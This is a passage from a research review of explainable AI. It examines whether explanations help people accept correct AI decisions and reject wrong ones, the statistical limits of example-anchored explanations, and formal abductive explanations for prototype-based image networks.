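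*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, by Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, measured how often people decided correctly, how often they agreed with the AI, and which parts of the display they relied on. In one study, 659 people identified handwritten digits, and in another, 665 people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, with either an inductive, deductive or abductive explanation or none. Here, induction means reasoning from particular cases to a general conclusion, deduction from a general rule to a particular case, and abduction from an observation to a plausible explanation of it. An abductive explanation in this study therefore comes with no proof that a set of facts guarantees the prediction.

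Inductive explanations, the style closest to reasoning from examples, were the most persuasive in both studies, even when the AI was wrong. Cau and colleagues conclude that these explanations led to overreliance on the AI. The effects of the other two styles depended on the task and on how uncertain the AI was. Participants relied mainly on the digit or the review itself, so explanations may have more influence when people can't judge the case directly.

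Anchoring uses both examples and rules, so a study that compares the two is more relevant to it. In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked healthy people to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose with the help of a system. Some participants received rules, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Others received two past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had. A control group received no explanation.

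Van der Waa and colleagues expected rules to improve understanding and examples to persuade. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow its advice, even when it was wrong. Neither led to better decisions than no explanation. They suggest this is because both kinds give details of a single decision and not the reasoning behind it. Anchored explanations have the same limitation.

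### Acceptance and warranted acceptance

These experiments show that examples can make people accept more decisions, but whether that is an improvement depends on which decisions they accept. Warranted acceptance means accepting right decisions and rejecting wrong ones. If a system is right in a share p of cases, and a person accepts a share A of its right decisions and a share B of its wrong ones, she responds correctly in a share

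W = pA + (1 − p)(1 − B)

of all cases. Suppose that an explanation raises both A and B by the same amount d, so that it persuades her equally well whether the system is right or wrong. W then changes by

pd − (1 − p)d = (2p − 1)d.

This is positive whenever the system is right more than half the time. If p is 75%, an explanation that adds four percentage points to both rates improves W by two points, even though she is no better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. So when an experiment reports only overall performance, an explanation that merely makes people accept more decisions can appear to help them judge which decisions are right.

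*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the two rates separately. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not a significant change. Overall, the share of appropriate responses rose by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. These gains fit the formula if the advice was right in about three quarters of cases, since 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 is about 3. If it had been right in a quarter of cases, the same changes in behavior would have lowered the overall share by about half a percentage point.

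*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people distinguish correct from incorrect advice. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice (p = 0.387). The study also doesn't establish that explanations make people accept more wrong advice. The odds of overriding wrong advice were 0.91 times as high with explanations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 1.20, so a modest change in either direction is possible.

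### Do explanations help people reject wrong decisions?

Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Later research has mostly not shown that explanations help people reject wrong advice, but some kinds of explanation don't make people accept more of it.

The broadest evidence comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks. People performed better with an AI system that explained its output than with no support, in comparisons covering 4,589 participants. But explanations added only a small gain over the AI's output alone, in comparisons covering 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true gain may be smaller still. It made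 no significant difference whether the explanation listed influential features, described a counterfactual or gave examples. This counts against the idea that examples are especially helpful, but they could still be especially persuasive, because Haag measured task performance, which combines accepting right advice with rejecting wrong advice.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared showing people a prediction alone with adding an explanation that a language model had written to be neutral, slightly persuasive or extremely persuasive. The type of explanation affected how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03) but not how accurate they were. They followed it more often with neutral or slightly persuasive explanations than with none, but the increase tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.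 Explanations written to be more persuasive therefore don't always persuade more, which is a reason not to assume that 50 covered cases convince people more than ten.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more wrong decisions than people who saw none. Adding written reasoning increased this over-reliance (p = 0.004), while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect (p = 0.48). A bare list of literals may be closer to highlighting, since it shows facts without an argument for the decision, while a list of past cases in which the same reason held is closer to an argument.

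One possible reason for the disappointing results is that checking an AI system's answer often takes as much work with an explanation as without one. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat users as weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. They argue that some studies found no effect because their explanations did not make checking easy enough.

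By this standard, anchoring helps with part of the task. The explainee doesn't have to check whether the facts guarantee the decision, because the proof establishes that, but she still has to check whether the decision is right. The explanation gives her a precise question for this. If it is "income over 30, no unpaid loan", she can ask whether she has ever known an applicant with both characteristics who didn't repay. The method has already searched the references on her list, so she only has to think of cases not on it.

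Feedback may also matter. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed 74 studies of people working with AI. When people also learned how their decisions had turned out, explanations tended to go with positive synergy, meaning that the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. The pattern comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, so it doesn't prove that feedback is the cause. Feedback would also be hard to provide for loan decisions, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

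### A well-anchored explanation of a wrong decision

If explanations don't reliably help people detect errors, how much should people believe on the basis of an anchored explanation? Such an explanation guarantees that the classifier gives the same decision to every instance it covers, and shows that this decision is right for k instances whose class the explainee knows, but it doesn't prove that the decision is right for x.

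Suppose a bank's classifier grants a loan exactly when an applicant earns over 30,000 and has no unpaid loan. A loan officer knows 20 applicants who met both conditions and repaid. A new applicant also meets both conditions, but his job ends next month and he will not repay. The explanation "income over 30,000, no unpaid loan" is proven, subset-minimal and 20-anchored, and it covers no opposing reference, but the decision is still wrong. All 20 applicants the officer knows had permanent contracts, so their cases contain no information about people who are about to lose their jobs.

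The worked example has the same weakness. The most anchored explanation, {a, not-c}, covers two supporting references, and condition b is true of both but false of x. If the right class depends on b, these references may provide no information about x. The seven references leave nine of the 16 rows unlabelled, including x, so there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign right classes to them. The explanation {a, not-c} is 2-anchored in all 512, but half of them put x in class 0.

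A program can detect this problem simply by listing the conditions on which all the covered references agree with one another but differ from x. In the loan example, it would report that every covered applicant had a permanent contract and the new applicant does not. The officer can then judge whether that difference matters. A long list of such differences would suggest that the covered cases, however many there are, are a poor guide to x.

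### How much the covered cases can show

Familiar cases can still be good evidence. Suppose that the explainee's references are a random sample of real cases and that x comes from the same population. Let e be the share of cases covered by the explanation for which the decision is wrong. If the explanation covers n references, the chance that none of them is an opposing one is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

This gives an upper limit on e. With 14 covered references and no opposing ones, an error rate above 19% is unlikely, because it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limits for other numbers are:

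| References covered, all supporting | Error rates above this are unlikely |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

More covered cases therefore justify more confidence, as the argument for anchoring assumes, but high confidence requires many cases. In Audemard and colleagues' experiments, the best explanations covered an average of about four references on wine and 14 on cleveland, even with the largest reference sets. A rule that is wrong half the time could still hold in four cases without an exception.

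Even these limits are too optimistic for an explanation that a program chose because it has no known exceptions. Suppose a decision has 20 possible explanations, each covering ten references and each wrong for 20% of the cases it covers. Each explanation has an 11% chance of covering no opposing references. If the 20 explanations cover separate sets of references, there is about a 90% chance that at least one covers no opposing references. The program returns that one, and its record looks perfect even though it is wrong as often as the others.

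The remedy is to test the explanation on separate references, as statisticians test trained models on separate data. A program can choose the explanation using half of the references and then count how many supporting and opposing references it covers in the other half. If it covers no opposing references in that second half, the limits in the table apply to the count. Splitting the references lowers the anchoring level because the search has fewer of them to use.

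### What excluding opposing references leaves out

In anchoring's favor, the ban on opposing references removes some bad explanations. In the worked example it eliminates {not-c, not-d}, and in the loan example one known applicant who met both conditions and didn't repay would disqualify the explanation. The more often a reason leads to wrong decisions, the more likely a good list of references is to expose it.

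But the ban removes the explanation and leaves the decision as it was. The program looks for another reason for the same decision, one that avoids the known mistake. Audemard and colleagues' extended example shows how misleading this can be. When they add 1001 to the references labelled 0, the explainee knows the right class of all four instances that differ from x in a single condition:

| Instance | Right class | Classifier's decision |
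|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1001 | 0 | 1 |
| 1010 | 1 | 1 |
| 1100 | 1 | 1 |

The classifier is wrong about two of the four references. Yet the most anchored explanations, {a, not-b, not-d} and {a, not-c, not-d}, each cover one supporting reference and no opposing one, so an explainee who is shown either explanation sees only a case the classifier got right. The two mistakes are the best reason to doubt the decision, and they determined which literals the explanation contains, but the explainee does not see them.

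A program can avoid this by listing the nearby references that the classifier gets wrong beside those that the explanation covers. This would probably make the explanation less persuasive, but it would give the explainee a better basis for accepting or rejecting the decision. The search has already identified the opposing references it had to exclude, so providing this information takes little extra computation. It would also show whether a reason never had exceptions or needed an additional literal to avoid them.

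### Prototype networks and their formal repair

Prototype networks start with examples and usually offer no proof, unlike anchoring, which starts with a proof and uses examples to choose among explanations. During training, such a network learns prototypes, which are parts of training images that are typical of a class. It classifies a new image by scoring how strongly each prototype appears in it, and explains the result by showing the prototypes with the highest scores. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) show in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that these explanations can mislead.

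Their example has two kinds of penguin and five prototypes. The weights determine how much each prototype's score counts toward each class:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image A | Score in image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

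For image A, the total is 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network answers "royal penguin". The prototype with the highest score is the royal beak, which seems a good reason for that answer. In image B, the royal beak has the same score and is again the highest, but the total is 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network answers "emperor penguin". The same explanation therefore applies to both images, even though the answers differ.

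An abductive latent explanation repairs this by adding prototype scores until they guarantee the class. "Latent" refers to the network's internal representation of the image, where it computes the scores. One version of the method adds prototypes in descending order of score and assumes that every prototype not yet included scores no higher than the last one added. For image A, the royal beak alone fails, because the other scores could be as high as 8. The next prototype is the neck patch, with a score of 3. The three remaining scores are then at most 3, and the largest possible lead of emperor over royal is

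10 × 3 + 10 × 3 + (7 − 5) × 3 − 10 × 8 = −14.

Since this is negative, the two scores guarantee "royal penguin". The neck patch is typical of the other species, but it is in the explanation because its moderate score limits the other scores. Someone who saw only the two pictures could easily misunderstand why the neck patch is there.

On real images, the guarantee takes many more prototypes. With the same version of the method, the average numbers were:

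| Dataset | Accuracy | Prototypes, right predictions | Prototypes, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 8.8 | – |
| Stanford Cars | 90% | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 84% | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 82% | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 72% | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62% | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The networks started with ten prototypes per class, or 1,000 for CIFAR-100, so an explanation on that dataset includes most of them. Soria and colleagues accept that explanations of this size are arguably not interpretable, but present this as a finding about prototype networks, which their designers describe as interpretable. They also conclude that nearly all ordinary explanations with ten prototypes are misleading, because the average explanation size is above ten on every dataset except MNIST. An average isn't enough to establish this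 for nearly all explanations. On Stanford Cars it is only 12.3 for correct predictions, so ten prototypes may well be enough for many images.

Another version of the method uses the distances between prototypes to limit the scores and can give much shorter explanations. On CIFAR-10, its explanations for correct predictions averaged 6.6 items instead of 36.9. On larger images, it counts each combination of a prototype and an image location as a separate item, and explanations become much longer. For wrong predictions on CUB200, the average was 98,000 items, which is every possible combination and therefore equivalent to a full description of the instance.

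All these lengths may be greater than necessary, because the proofs cover every combination of scores within the limits, including combinations no image could produce. This has the same effect as leaving out a domain theory.

The difference in explanation length between right and wrong predictions may be the most useful result for people deciding whether to accept an answer. On Stanford Cars, explanations of wrong predictions were 11 times as long as those of right ones, and Soria and colleagues suggest using length as a sign of uncertainty. On CIFAR-100 they were only 8% longer, which is probably too little to be useful. We also can't tell from these averages how often a long explanation belongs to a wrong prediction. If length proves to be a reliable sign, a system could warn users that an explanation needed far more prototypes than usual, without showing them hundreds of pictures. Soria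 and colleagues did not test whether such a warning would lead people to reject more wrong answers.
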